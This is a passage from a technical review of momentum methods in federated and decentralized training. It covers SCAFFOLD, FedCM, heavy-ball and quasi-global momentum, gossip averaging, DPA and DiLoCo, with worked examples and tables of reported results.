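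The extra memory increases communication. As Karimireddy and colleagues describe it, SCAFFOLD sends two vectors the size of the model in each direction, twice as much as plain averaging. *Stochastic Controlled Averaging for Federated Learning with Communication Compression* (2023) gives an equivalent version in which each worker uploads only one vector, the difference between its average local step and c. The server can update both x and c from these differences. Workers still download two vectors. They also do so in FedCM, unless they keep the previous shared model and use it to recover m.

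Stored control variates also go stale. A phone that trains once a month, for example, would correct its steps with a month-old gradient. When Xu and colleagues moved from 100 workers with 10% participation to 500 workers with 2%, SCAFFOLD lost about 6 points on CIFAR-10, while FedCM lost about 1.

### Two workers who take turns

FedCM stores nothing on the workers, which makes it attractive for phones, but the full-participation theorem doesn't cover them. Zaccone, Karimireddy and Masone ask in *On the Limits of Momentum in Decentralized and Federated Optimization* whether momentum alone can still remove the effect of heterogeneity when workers are absent. They choose a case that should favour momentum, with two workers who alternate:

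f₁(x) = (μ/2)x² + Gx and f₂(x) = (μ/2)x² − Gx

The joint minimum is at 0. Both losses have the same curvature μ, so with both workers present, averaging would settle at 0 after any number of local steps. G measures how far their gradients differ. With one local step per round, server momentum and FedCM become the same update:

x_t = x_{t−1} − η(1 − β)∇f_t(x_{t−1}) + β(x_{t−1} − x_{t−2})

where f_t is the loss of the worker whose turn it is. The model never settles. Worker 1 pulls it one way, worker 2 pulls it back, and it ends up alternating between A and −A. Putting these two values into the update and solving for A gives

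A = η(1 − β)G / (2(1 + β) − μη(1 − β))

For μ = G = 1 and η(1 − β) = 0.1, the amplitude is 0.053 without momentum and 0.027 with β = 0.9, so momentum halves the amplitude but does not bring it to zero. The reduction is larger if η itself is 0.1 in both cases, so that a steady gradient eventually moves the model equally far per round. The amplitude with β = 0.9 is then 0.0026, twenty times smaller than without momentum.

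A smaller η shrinks the cycle, but it also slows the approach from the starting point. Over T rounds, η has to be at least of order 1/(μT) for the model to arrive at all. The amplitude is then of order G/(μT), and the error in the loss is

f(x) − f(0) = Θ(G²/(μT²))

where Θ means that the error is of exactly this order. Momentum changes the constant and leaves both G and the power of T in place. More local steps do not help, and with several of them FedCM depends on G slightly more than server momentum does.

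Zaccone, Karimireddy and Masone also let the step shrink as η/t^p. The error is of order G²/(μt^(2p)) for p below 1, so it falls more slowly than with the best constant step. At p = 1 it can match that step if η is large enough. For p above 1 the steps shrink so quickly that the model stops short, at a distance that depends on G and on where it started. With G = 100, a start at the optimum and a million rounds, the final distances from the optimum were:

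| Schedule, with momentum | Distance from the optimum |
|---|---|
| Constant, tuned to the number of rounds | 0.000025 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.025 |
| p = 1 | 0.000025 |
| p = 2 | 48 |
| Multiplied by 0.9999 each round | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

The last row weakens their general claim that any schedule decaying faster than 1/t gets stuck. If the step size shrinks by 0.01% per round, the steps add up to 10,000 times the initial step size. That is enough to make the effect of the starting point negligible, and the cycle dies away as the step size shrinks. The same schedule does as well without momentum, so with exact gradients, a suitable schedule can make the effect of G negligible with or without momentum.

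### Giving every worker equal weight

Ordinary momentum gives the most weight to recent rounds, so it favours the workers that trained last. If a tenth of the workers take part in each round, in a fixed rotation, and β is 0.9, the newest group has 2.6 times the weight of the oldest. *Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Generalized Heavy-Ball Momentum* (Zaccone, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2023) proposes averaging the last τ rounds with equal weight before adding them to the momentum. If a share C of the workers takes part in each round, again in a fixed rotation, and τ = 1/C, the average includes every worker exactly once.

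This needs cyclic participation, in which fixed groups of workers take turns in a fixed order. Under this condition, with smooth losses and bounded noise, Zaccone and colleagues prove the same rate that FedAvg-M has under full participation, without assuming a bound on heterogeneity. The noise term falls with the total number of workers instead of the number in each round. However, most gradients in the window come from older versions of the shared model. The resulting error grows with τ, and the largest local learning rate that the theorem allows falls as 1/√τ.

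The form of the update matters. When the last two pseudo-gradients enter the momentum with equal weight, the two workers who take turns cause no trouble, because G and −G cancel at x = 0 and the model can rest there. The algorithm that Zaccone and colleagues ran uses a cheaper substitute, the distance the shared model has travelled over the last τ rounds. With one local step it is

x_t = x_{t−1} − ηg_t + (β/τ)(x_{t−1} − x_{t−τ−1})

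In a two-round cycle the model returns to the same place every second round, so for τ = 2 the last bracket is zero and the update reduces to plain averaging. The cycle persists with amplitude ηG/(2 − μη), or 0.053 for η = 0.1. More generally, any cycle of length τ that plain averaging falls into is also a cycle of this algorithm. *On the Limits of Momentum* names generalised heavy-ball momentum as the only momentum method known to avoid its negative result. By this calculation, the equal-weight average avoids that result but the substitute does not.

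The substitute can still help in practice. Over a full rotation, the differences between workers' updates largely cancel, so the distance travelled reflects the direction they share, and momentum speeds up only that direction. In their experiments, Zaccone and colleagues sampled workers at random instead of in rotation. Ten rounds with 10 of 100 workers then reach about 65 different workers on average. In their analysis, the error from missing workers scales with the square of the share of workers missed. That square is about 0.12 for ten such rounds and 0.81 for a single round. Random sampling therefore keeps most of the benefit, but the convergence guarantee no longer holds.

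The main comparison used CIFAR-100 with 100 workers, 10 of which took part in each round, and every method was tuned separately. LocalGHBM and FedHBM are variants in which each worker computes the momentum from the shared model it received when it last took part, so they need no extra communication. In the uneven split, each worker has data from only one class, which is the most extreme case.

| Method | ResNet-20, uneven | ResNet-20, even | Small CNN, uneven | Small CNN, even |
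|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 24.7% | 58.6% | 38.3% | 49.7% |
| Server momentum | 24.8% | 58.7% | 42.1% | 50.7% |
| FedCM | 22.2% | 53.1% | 36.0% | 50.2% |
| SCAFFOLD | 30.7% | 58.0% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| SCAFFOLD-M | 30.9% | 60.1% | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| LocalGHBM | 38.2% | 62.0% | 50.3% | 51.9% |
| FedHBM | 42.5% | 62.5% | 50.4% | 52.0% |

On the uneven split, FedCM does worse than plain averaging, whereas Xu and colleagues found the opposite on much milder splits. Server momentum gains almost nothing with ResNet-20 and 3.8 points with the small network, far less than the 47 points Hsu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The two studies differ in their data, models and tuning of the plain baseline, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters most. Adding momentum to SCAFFOLD changes little on uneven data, as its theorem would suggest.

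Even FedHBM loses 20 points to uneven data with ResNet-20, although it loses under 2 on the small network. Lei and colleagues ran thirteen methods, including SCAFFOLD and server momentum, on handwritten characters and report that all of them ended up worse as the split became more uneven. These results do not contradict the theorems, which concern the training loss and do not determine test accuracy or which flat point the model finds.

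With tens of thousands of workers and around 1% or fewer taking part, Zaccone and colleagues tuned τ by search instead of setting it to 1/C. The version in which the server supplies the old model did best, though it uses 1.5 times the traffic of plain averaging. On a landmark-recognition task, it reached 65.9% accuracy, against 60.3% for plain averaging and 61.5% for server momentum. On next-word prediction with Stack Overflow posts, it reached 27.0%, against 24.0% for plain averaging. SCAFFOLD failed to converge in some of these runs.

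### Limits that no averaging method can beat

Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound, mentioned earlier, shows that plain averaging has an error of order G²/(μR²) after R rounds on some losses with curvature of at least μ, even with all workers present and exact gradients. The two-worker drift example shows where the R² comes from. The resting point is about (3/8)η(H − 1) from the optimum, and η must be at least about 1/(HR) for the model to reach the resting point within R rounds. The remaining distance is then of order 1/R, so the loss error is of order 1/R². Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore takes ten times as many rounds, whereas ordinary gradient descent needs only a fixed number of additional rounds.

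An operator can get around this on a given problem by making the local learning rate tiny and the outer step large. The workers then barely move, so each worker's gradient stays nearly the same across its local steps, and the method becomes gradient descent, which has no drift and no benefit from local steps. This doesn't work for another class of losses, where Patel and colleagues' construction, described earlier, shows that an error of order 1/R remains for every choice of step sizes.

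Control variates can do better, because they correct the local steps themselves. For quadratic losses with full participation, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the number of rounds SCAFFOLD needs, leaving out noise and logarithms, is proportional to

L/(μH) + δ/μ

where δ is the largest difference between any worker's curvature and the average curvature. If all workers have the same curvature, H local steps cut the number of rounds by a factor of H, however far apart their minima lie. If the curvatures differ a lot, the second term dominates and more local steps do not help.

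Because random batches are noisy, no method that learns from them can guarantee an average squared gradient below the order of √(LDσ²/(nHR)) under the two assumptions of the FedAvg-M theorem. Cheng and colleagues take this result from a 2019 paper by Arjevani and others. Neither momentum nor control variates can improve on this limit. Under the stronger assumption that the loss on each single example is smooth, and not just each worker's average loss, a variance-reduced version of FedAvg-M lowers the noise term to (LDσ/(nHR))^(2/3).

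The last limit is that these methods need workers to return. Zaccone and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Patel, Wang and others that no method can guarantee convergence under arbitrary heterogeneity when workers are drawn from a large population with no assurance that any will return. SCAFFOLD needs workers to return so that it can use their stored gradients, and generalised heavy-ball momentum needs them to return in rotation. Phones in a very large population come close to the setting of the proof. A fixed group of hospitals or companies does not, because the same members can take part in every round.

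## What can momentum do when there is no server?

FedCM's shared direction and SCAFFOLD's control variates both need a server that combines the workers' contributions and sends the result back. A gossip network has no server, so no worker receives the average update. Momentum could still bring the workers' models into agreement sooner and reduce the loss faster. The effect on agreement is easiest to study without training.

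### Reaching agreement faster

Suppose 16 workers in a ring each hold a number and must compute the average of all 16. In each round, every worker replaces its number with the equally weighted average of its own and its two neighbors' numbers, as in the earlier ring of four. Any disagreement among them is a sum of waves around the ring, and every round multiplies each wave by its own fixed factor, an eigenvalue of the mixing matrix. A wave with k cycles around the ring has the factor 1/3 + (2/3)cos(2πk/16). The wave with k = 1 fades most slowly, with a factor λ ≈ 0.949, and takes 89 rounds to shrink a hundredfold.

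A worker that also keeps its number from the round before can do much better. Write Wx for the result of ordinary gossip on the numbers x. The two-step version is

x_{t+1} = (1 + c)·Wx_t − c·x_{t−1}

where c is a momentum constant. The workers send the same messages as before, and the overall average doesn't change because the coefficients add up to 1. For a wave with factor λ, trying a solution that shrinks by z per round gives

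z² − (1 + c)λz + c = 0.

The two roots multiply to c, so when they are complex, both have size √c. Lowering c makes the wave fade faster until the roots become real, and then the larger one starts to grow. The best c is at that boundary, where (1 + c)²λ² = 4c, and the shrinkage per round is

√c = λ / (1 + √(1 − λ²)) ≈ 0.722.

At that rate a hundredfold reduction takes about 15 rounds. Momentum needs a few rounds to build up, so the recursion takes 21, or 17 if c varies optimally from round to round. The advantage grows with the size of the ring. With 32 workers, plain gossip needs 358 rounds and the two-step rate gives 29, so doubling the ring quadruples the number of rounds for plain gossip but only doubles it at the two-step rate.

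*Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (Kluger, Attia and Koren, 2026) describes accelerated gossip as Nesterov momentum applied to a quadratic loss that measures disagreement between nodes. Minimizing this loss is an easy problem with a fixed solution. Training is harder because every gradient step creates new disagreement.

### Where gossip training comes to rest

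The two workers with minima at 1 and −1 show the effect. Suppose each worker repeatedly takes one gradient step with learning rate 0.1, then mixes three quarters of its own model with a quarter of the other's. Worker 1 settles at −0.304 and worker 2 at −0.565. Their average is −0.435, while the joint minimum is −0.5. Client drift in the earlier sense plays no part, because the workers take only one local step per exchange. The error arises because each worker computes its gradient at its own model, so the two gradients cancel at two different models instead of at a shared one.

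Versini, Mangold and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD*, prove that this cancellation holds for any network when the losses are strongly convex, meaning that their curvature never falls below some positive number. They also show that, to first order, the error equals the learning rate times a matrix that depends on the network, applied to the workers' gradients at the joint optimum. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two workers settle at −0.478 and −0.507, and the error of their average falls from 0.065 to 0.007. The error vanishes if every worker averages with all the others or if all the workers share a minimum. The formula also implies that, for quadratic losses with equal curvature, the average of the models is correct even though the individual models differ, as in federated averaging.

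The variance that gradient noise causes in each worker's model, by contrast, falls to first order as 1/n with n workers. This holds for any network, even if the models are never averaged at the end, so a sparse network mainly adds bias. On large rings, though, higher-order terms eventually dominate, and in experiments adding workers stopped helping.

Since the bias is proportional to the learning rate, training twice, with rates η and η/2, then doubling the second result and subtracting the first cancels most of it. In the two-worker example, rates of 0.1 and 0.05 give averages of −0.435 and −0.465, which combine to −0.495. In a small logistic regression with 12 workers, Versini and colleagues' version of this method cut the error from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. The method requires both runs to approach the same optimum, which is not a safe assumption for neural networks, and their analysis does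 not include momentum.

### Why a private buffer is not enough

The obvious way to add momentum to gossip is for each worker to keep a running sum of its own gradients, m_i ← βm_i + g_i, step along m_i, and exchange models as usual. Once the models stop changing, worker i's gradient is constant, so m_i settles at g_i/(1 − β), which is ten times the gradient when β = 0.9. The workers therefore rest exactly where they would under plain gossip with a learning rate ten times larger. In the two-worker example, with a rate of 0.01 and local momentum of 0.9, they again rest at −0.304 and −0.565. As in federated averaging, local momentum strengthens each worker's pull towards its own minimum.

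Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two workers moving in a plane. Both start at (0, 0), but one worker's minimum is at (0, 5) and the other's is at (4, 0). All gradient steps have the same length, and each leads straight towards the worker's own minimum. The workers average their models after every step. With β = 0.9, the shared model gets closer to the joint minimum than without momentum, but it oscillates on the way. Once the model lies on the line between the two minima, the workers' gradients are opposite, and each momentum buffer can grow to ten times its worker's gradient while the two buffers average to zero.

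In the example, the workers average fully after every step, so the average of their buffers equals the single buffer a server would keep. The shared model therefore moves exactly as it would with global momentum, and the swings come from momentum itself. Private buffers do harm when averaging is incomplete, as on a ring, which the example does not show. The opposing pulls then reach different workers in different amounts.

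### Quasi-global momentum

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to build the buffer from what happened to the worker's model after it mixed with its neighbours. Worker i goes through these steps in each round, starting with an empty buffer m̂_i:

1. Compute a gradient g_i at its own model x_i.
2. Add the buffer to it: m_i = βm̂_i + g_i.
3. Take a step: x_i′ = x_i − ηm_i.
4. Exchange x_i′ with its neighbours and average: x_i⁺ = Σ_j w_ij x_j′.
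5. Measure how far its model moved over the whole round: d_i = (x_i − x_i⁺)/η.
6. Update the buffer: m̂_i ← μm̂_i + (1 − μ)d_i, then continue from x_i⁺.

The workers send only their models, as in plain gossip. Lin and colleagues set μ = β throughout, which leaves no extra parameter to tune. The pseudo-gradient d_i includes the neighbours' steps and the pull towards agreement. Over several rounds, contributions from workers further away also reach d_i.

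The gain is clearest once the models stop moving. Each d_i is then zero and the buffer empties, so the workers settle where plain gossip with rate η would put them. In the two-worker example with a rate of 0.01, they settle at −0.478 and −0.507. While the models are still moving in a common direction, the buffer is full and the steps are 1/(1 − β) times larger. The method therefore combines the speed of a large learning rate with the bias of a small one, much as FedCM's blended direction does when a server is available. With a single worker and β = μ = 0.9, the buffer keeps 99% of its content at each step, so it reaches back about 100 steps rather than the ten that either coefficient alone would suggest.

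Lin and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the momentum speeds up agreement. To test it they removed the gradients and the learning rate, which leaves

x_i ← Σ_j w_ij (x_j − βm̂_j), with m̂_i ← μm̂_i + (1 − μ)(x_i − x_i⁺).

On a ring, this reached a consensus distance of about 10⁻² sooner than plain gossip, but the advantage is short-lived. On the ring of 16 with β = μ = 0.9, the slowest wave of disagreement reaches zero after about 20 rounds, when 35% of it remains under plain gossip. It then changes sign and grows to 30% of its starting size around round 37, compared with 15% under plain gossip. In the long run its size is multiplied by about 0.969 each round, so it decays more slowly than under plain gossip (0.949) and much more slowly than under the best two-step method (0.722). Faster agreement may help early in each stretch of training, but it is unlikely to account for most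 of the benefit.

### What the theorem covers

Lin and colleagues prove that quasi-global momentum converges for smooth losses with bounded gradient noise σ² and a heterogeneity bound ζ². Leaving out constants, the number of steps needed to bring the average squared gradient down to ε is

Lσ²/(nε²) + Lζ̃/(ρε^{3/2}) + (L/ε)·(1/ρ + 1/((1 − μ)(1 − β)²))

where L is the smoothness constant, ρ the spectral gap and ζ̃² = ζ² + 2σ² when μ = β. The first term is the price of noise, and it falls with the number of workers. The second is the price of uneven data on a sparse network. Both match the best known analysis of gossip without momentum.

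The theorem requires β/(1 − β) ≤ ρ/21. For the ring of 16, ρ is about 0.099, so β can be at most about 0.005. The experiments use β = 0.9, which makes β/(1 − β) about 1,900 times the limit. Even if every worker averaged with every other, giving ρ = 1, β could be at most about 0.045. At the largest β allowed on the ring, the method amounts to plain gossip with steps about half a percent longer. The theorem therefore shows that a very small amount of quasi-global momentum does no harm, but it doesn't explain why a large amount helps. The proof treats differences between the workers' buffers as an error that mixing has to keep small, so it can't show any benefit from them. Lin and colleagues say that the method works well in practice even when the condition is not met.

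### Tracking the average gradient

Other methods remove ζ² from the bound altogether. In gradient tracking, each worker keeps an estimate v_i of the average gradient across the whole network:

x_i ← Σ_j w_ij x_j − ηv_i
v_i ← Σ_j w_ij v_j + (new g_i − old g_i)

Each v_i starts as the worker's own first gradient. Mixing never changes an average, so the average of the v_i always equals the average of the workers' newest gradients, and repeated mixing brings each v_i close to it. When the models stop moving, every v_i must be zero, so the models must agree and the average gradient at their common model must be zero. In the two-worker example, both workers settle at exactly −0.5 at any learning rate small enough for the method to be stable. However, each worker sends v_i as well as x_i, which doubles the traffic.

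Momentum tracking applies the same idea to momentum. In *Improved Convergence for Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Biased Gradients* (Xu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), each worker keeps a private average m_i ← (1 − a)m_i + a·g_i, where a is the weight on the fresh gradient. The tracking step then uses the change in m_i instead of the change in g_i. The method also allows gradients with a systematic error, such as compressed ones. If that error is absent or does not grow with the gradient, the method's bound does not contain ζ², whereas the bounds the paper lists for plain gossip and for gossip with local momentum both contain ζ²/ρ.

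Their condition on momentum is the reverse of Lin and colleagues'. It requires a ≤ (1 − λ)/(4√n), which is about 0.003 for the ring of 16, so the buffer has to keep at least 99.7% of its content at every step. The tracker only has to follow changes in m_i, which heavy momentum keeps small. Lin and colleagues' condition permits almost no momentum on the same network. The two conditions don't contradict each other because they apply to different algorithms, but neither is a guide to choosing β.

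A method called D² corrects the bias without sending a second vector. Each worker remembers its previous model and gradient, and the network computes

x_{t+1} = W(2x_t − x_{t−1} − η(g_t − g_{t−1})).

If the models stop moving, the gradient terms cancel and x = Wx, so the workers agree. If the first step is an ordinary gossip step, the average model always moves by −η times the average gradient, so the average gradient must be zero when the models stop. This argument assumes a constant learning rate. People usually train image models with a rate that drops tenfold at set points, and at each drop the previous movement x_t − x_{t−1} is ten times too large for the new rate.

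### How the methods compare on images

Lin and colleagues tested all of these except momentum tracking on CIFAR-10, with 16 workers in a ring and class mixes drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. They used ResNet-EvoNorm-20, a 20-layer image network whose normalisation layers do not depend on the other images in a batch (batch normalisation did far worse when the data were very uneven). They trained for 300 passes over the data and tuned the learning rate separately for each method and setting. The table gives mean test accuracy, over three runs for nearly every entry.

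| Method | Extra data sent | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gossip SGD | none | 88.88% | 74.55% |
| Gradient tracking | second vector to neighbours | 87.36% | 66.16% |
| D² | none | 74.89% | 49.80% |
| D², adapted to changing learning rates | none | 85.70% | 69.18% |
| Local Nesterov momentum | none | 89.98% | 77.48% |
| Local Nesterov momentum with gradient tracking | second vector to neighbours | 90.38% | 78.64% |
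| Local momentum, buffers averaged over all workers | global average every step | 90.96% | 81.22% |
| Quasi-global Nesterov momentum | none | 91.28% | 82.20% |
| Training on pooled data | not applicable | 92.18% | 92.18% |

The ranking is close to the opposite of what the bounds suggest. The methods whose bounds contain no ζ² do worse than plain gossip unless they also have momentum, and the best method has a bound that does contain it. The bounds describe how the error eventually shrinks, but these networks train for a fixed time with noisy gradients, and tracking does not reduce that noise. Quasi-global momentum did at least as well as averaged buffers without the global communication, so it does more than imitate a global buffer. At α = 0.1 the runs of a single method varied by one to three points, so the gap between 81.22% and 82.20% is too small to matter, while the lead over local momentum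 is more reliable.

Private buffers do not easily explain one result. When all 16 workers fully averaged their models after every step but kept their own buffers, accuracy at α = 0.1 was 71.24%, lower than on the ring. Full averaging makes private buffers equivalent to a shared one, so this run should have come close to pooled training, apart from differences in how workers draw their batches. Something besides the buffers must have lowered its accuracy.

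The gains carry over to other tasks but are smaller. On ImageNet at α = 0.1, a ring of 16 workers reached 53.15% accuracy with local momentum and 56.50% with quasi-global momentum, compared with 69.55% for pooled training. Lin and colleagues also built a version of Adam with a quasi-global buffer and used it to fine-tune DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news stories into four topics. It raised accuracy from 87.29% to 88.33%, which is not much more than the variation between runs.

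### Averaging the model over time as well

Ghaderyan and Werner (2026), in *DPA*, combine quasi-global momentum with primal averaging, in which training returns a slow running average of the models it passes through. Each worker keeps a fast model y, which takes the optimisation steps, and a slow model x, which is the output. In each round it does the following:

1. Blend the two into z = p·y + (1 − p)·x and compute the gradient g at z.
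2. Step the fast model to y − η(β₁u + g), where u is the quasi-global buffer, and average the result with the neighbours' to get the new y.
3. Update the buffer from the movement of y: u ← (1 − β₂)u + β₂(old y − new y)/η.
4. Move the slow model a little way towards the new y, to (1 − q)·x + q·y, and average that with the neighbours' too.

In the experiments, q falls from 0.005 to 0.0001, so the output averages over hundreds and later thousands of steps. This smoothing allows the fast model to use a very large learning rate. Ghaderyan and Werner set it to 5 on CIFAR, while the competing methods used between 0.05 and 0.1.

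Over T steps, their bound on the average squared gradient is D₁/√(nT) + D₂n/T. The constant D₂ contains ζ², so uneven data slow the method only through the second term, which shrinks faster as T grows. As with Lin and colleagues' theorem, the conditions exclude the settings that work in the experiments. They require β₁ to be at most a small multiple of the spectral gap, but the experiments on rings use 0.90 and 0.95. With the experiments' values of p and q, the largest learning rate they allow is less than 10⁻⁵/L.

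DPA sends two vectors to each neighbour in each step. A variant called DPA-1G sends one, by skipping the gradient in every fifth step and using that step's message to mix the slow models. The theorem doesn't cover this variant. The table shows results for all methods after training ResNet-20 for 200 passes on a ring of 16 workers at α = 0.01. The columns marked "extra gossip" show the competing methods after 51 more rounds of plain gossip with no training.

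| Method | Vectors sent per step | CIFAR-10 | With extra gossip | CIFAR-100 | With extra gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gossip SGD | 1 | 29.8% | 48.6% | 16.1% | 31.5% |
| Gradient tracking | 2 | 58.4% | 61.4% | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Momentum tracking | 2 | 48.2% | 43.2% | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| Quasi-global momentum | 1 | 61.5% | 74.4% | 33.6% | 48.5% |
| Quasi-global momentum with update tracking | 1 | 66.5% | 77.8% | 35.5% | 48.0% |
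| DPA-1G | 1 | 78.6% | – | 48.8% | – |
| DPA | 2 | 82.0% | – | 52.0% | – |

Update tracking, introduced in 2023, tracks changes in the models rather than in the gradients, so it needs no second vector. Ghaderyan and Werner compared methods at equal communication by training those that send one vector for 400 passes. In that comparison, DPA beat its best competitor by 7.48 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.03 on CIFAR-100.

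Two details make those leads look less secure. The competitors' accuracy fell late in training, and at 80% of the communication budget DPA led by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.9 on CIFAR-100. More importantly, in the comparison at equal passes, the extra gossip cut DPA's lead over the best competitor to 4.21 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.49 on CIFAR-100. Much of the competitors' deficit was therefore disagreement between workers, which gossip can remove after training. The 51 rounds of gossip added little to the 19,600 steps of training. On this ring, 51 plain rounds reduce the slowest wave of disagreement to 7%, and the two-step method from the start of this section would do the same in about 14.

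The advantage also depends on the network. With 32 workers in a ring, DPA beat quasi-global momentum with update tracking by 15.9 points on CIFAR-10. With the same number of workers in better-connected networks, its lead was 0.46 points on a torus and 0.09 on a Dyck graph. With VGG-11, a different image model, DPA trailed by 1.8 points on the ring of 32 at α = 0.1. DPA was 1.6 points ahead even when every worker had a random share of the data, so part of its gain does not come from handling uneven data. Ghaderyan and Werner tuned DPA themselves but took most of the competitors' settings from published code. All the models were small image classifiers, trained on networks of 16 or 32 simulated workers.

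Lin and colleagues' table can be checked against Ghaderyan and Werner's runs, because both include a 16-worker ring at α = 0.1 with a 20-layer EvoNorm network on CIFAR-10. The two agree closely on quasi-global momentum, at 81.7% and 82.2%. Plain gossip reached only 57.7% in Ghaderyan and Werner's runs, compared with 74.6% in Lin and colleagues'. Gradient tracking beat plain gossip by 12 points in Ghaderyan and Werner's runs but trailed it by 8 in Lin and colleagues'. The runs differ in length and tuning, so a method's reported gain over plain gossip is much less reliable than the reported accuracy of the better methods.

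### Momentum for agreement and for descent together

Quasi-global momentum is meant to do both jobs with one buffer, but Kluger and colleagues separate them. Their algorithm works in blocks of B rounds. During a block, each worker computes B gradients at a fixed point while running accelerated gossip on its current model. By the end of the block, the workers' models nearly agree, and the workers use them to choose the point for the next block, with Nesterov momentum on the descent. Gradients always arrive one block late, so the algorithm adds a momentum term that anticipates where the model will have moved.

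Disagreement between workers acts as a persistent error in the gradient, and accelerated methods amplify such errors if nothing controls them. Here the error shrinks geometrically within each block, so a network with much more uneven data needs only slightly longer blocks. For convex losses with N gradients in total, Kluger and colleagues bound the final error by

σR/√N + LR²n²/(ρN²)

up to logarithmic factors, where R is the distance from the starting point to the optimum and ρ is here 1 − λ, without the squaring in Lin and colleagues' definition. The heterogeneity at the optimum appears only inside a logarithm. They also prove that no method of the same general type can do better, apart from the logarithms.

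The bound gives the number of workers that can share a fixed total of N gradients before the network starts to hurt accuracy. This limit is of order √ρ·N^{3/4} for the new method, compared with ρ√N for the best earlier method and ρN^{1/4} for plain gossip SGD on uneven data. On a ring of n workers, ρ falls as 13/n². For a hundred million gradients, ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits on a ring are about 1,900 workers for the new method, 50 for the earlier one and 11 for plain gossip.

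These figures are for convex problems, and the supporting experiments are synthetic least-squares fits on rings and tori. In a neural network, each worker would compute many gradients at the same parameters before updating the model, which amounts to training with very large batches. Whether this would beat the cruder quasi-global buffer on real models is untested.

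## Is the momentum used for large language models the kind the theorems cover?

Most of the experiments so far used small image models. Researchers who train language models across separate clusters usually use DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), and no theorem covers it fully. The theorems that let the workers' data differ without limit concern other kinds of momentum. The most detailed theorems on DiLoCo's kind assume that all workers draw from the same data.

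### DiLoCo and its outer optimiser

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to clusters with slow links between them. One round goes as follows.

1. Every worker copies the shared model x.
2. Each worker takes H = 500 steps of AdamW on its own data.
3. The workers send their pseudo-gradients, which are averaged into Δ.
4. The outer optimiser updates v ← 0.9v + Δ, then x ← x − 0.7(Δ + 0.9v).

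Each worker applies AdamW to its own gradients. AdamW is the rule that FedAdam uses on the server, with a slight shrinking of the parameters added at every step. Step 4 is Nesterov server momentum with β = 0.9 and an outer step size γ = 0.7 (DiLoCo's users call γ the outer learning rate). If Δ were the same in every round, the shared model would move by 1.33Δ in the first round and eventually by 7Δ per round. The main run had 128 rounds and started from a model that had already trained for 24,000 steps.

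The workers receive no shared direction during their 500 steps, so this is not the momentum that FedCM uses inside the local steps. AdamW keeps a running average of gradients, but each worker computes it from its own data, which makes it local momentum. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising these averages as well, but this tripled the traffic without a significant improvement, so each worker keeps its own.

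They also compared four outer optimisers, tuning the outer step size of each between 0.1 and 1. Nesterov momentum did best. Plain averaging did poorly even at its best step size, 0.5. The best Nesterov setting has an effective step size of 7, which is 14 times larger. But a larger step alone would probably not have closed the gap, since plain averaging worked best with a step size below the top of its range.

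In DiLoCo, Adam as the outer optimiser was unstable until its constant ε was raised to 0.1, and it still did poorly. Reddi and colleagues had found adaptive server steps very useful for text with rare words, but their workers used SGD. DiLoCo's workers use AdamW, which already gives every parameter its own step size, so an adaptive server may help less.

Muon, a newer optimiser, makes the update to each weight matrix roughly equal in size in all directions. MuLoCo is DiLoCo with Muon in place of AdamW for the local steps, and it keeps Nesterov momentum as the outer optimiser. Using Muon as the outer optimiser seems to work less well. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), a rough equivalent of that setup had 3.4% higher loss than IsoLoCo, which orthogonalises the pseudo-gradients and then applies Nesterov momentum.

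### Outer momentum with a single worker

With one worker there is nothing to average and no data differ, so outer momentum has no client drift to correct. It helps anyway. Douillard and colleagues ran DiLoCo on one worker, applying the outer step to its own movement every 500 steps, and the model trained faster and ended with lower perplexity than with AdamW alone. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

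In *SNOO*, Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025) at Meta studied this one-worker version and found that DiLoCo did best with a single worker. In Douillard and colleagues' runs, more workers gave lower perplexity, but each worker took the same number of steps however many workers there were, so eight workers processed eight times as much text as one.

Kallusky and colleagues measured the gain as a compute factor, meaning how much more computation AdamW would need to reach the same loss. They fitted a curve of loss against computation for each method and compared the curves. For open models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters, the factor rose from 1.4 to 1.69. In production runs using up to 10²³ arithmetic operations, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.75 for ordinary models and from 1.2 to 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. The loss itself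 changed much less, and in the largest runs it was 2% to 4% lower on three benchmarks. Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a small drop in loss gives a large compute factor, and the factor depends heavily on the fitted curve.

In *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2026), Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues, also at Meta, found a smaller gain than Kallusky and colleagues. On a 160-million-parameter model, one-worker DiLoCo reached AdamW's final loss in up to 6.3% fewer steps. The gain grew with the number of inner steps up to 64 and disappeared at 128. In one of Kallusky and colleagues' runs, a 300-million-parameter model with an outer update every 100 steps needed 22% fewer steps.

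Defazio and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging the model over time. Nesterov momentum is equivalent to keeping a fast model and a slowly moving average of it, and computing gradients at a blend of the two, much as DPA does in a gossip network. Their method updates the average at every step instead of every few dozen steps, and needed 8.7% fewer steps than AdamW on the same model. Since it has no rounds, the benefit does not depend on treating many steps as one pseudo-gradient. Kallusky and colleagues also suspect an averaging effect, because their method produced smaller weights and overfitted less when the training data contained duplicates.

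Averaging over time would also explain how DiLoCo can match or beat training that synchronises at every step. The comparison is usually with AdamW alone, which lacks outer momentum. The gain from momentum can then hide the cost of averaging rarely. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, measured both effects with eight workers whose data were alike. The final losses for a 512-million-parameter model were:

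| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| AdamW, synchronised at every step | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, averaging every 15 steps | 2.760 |
| The same without outer momentum | 2.868 |

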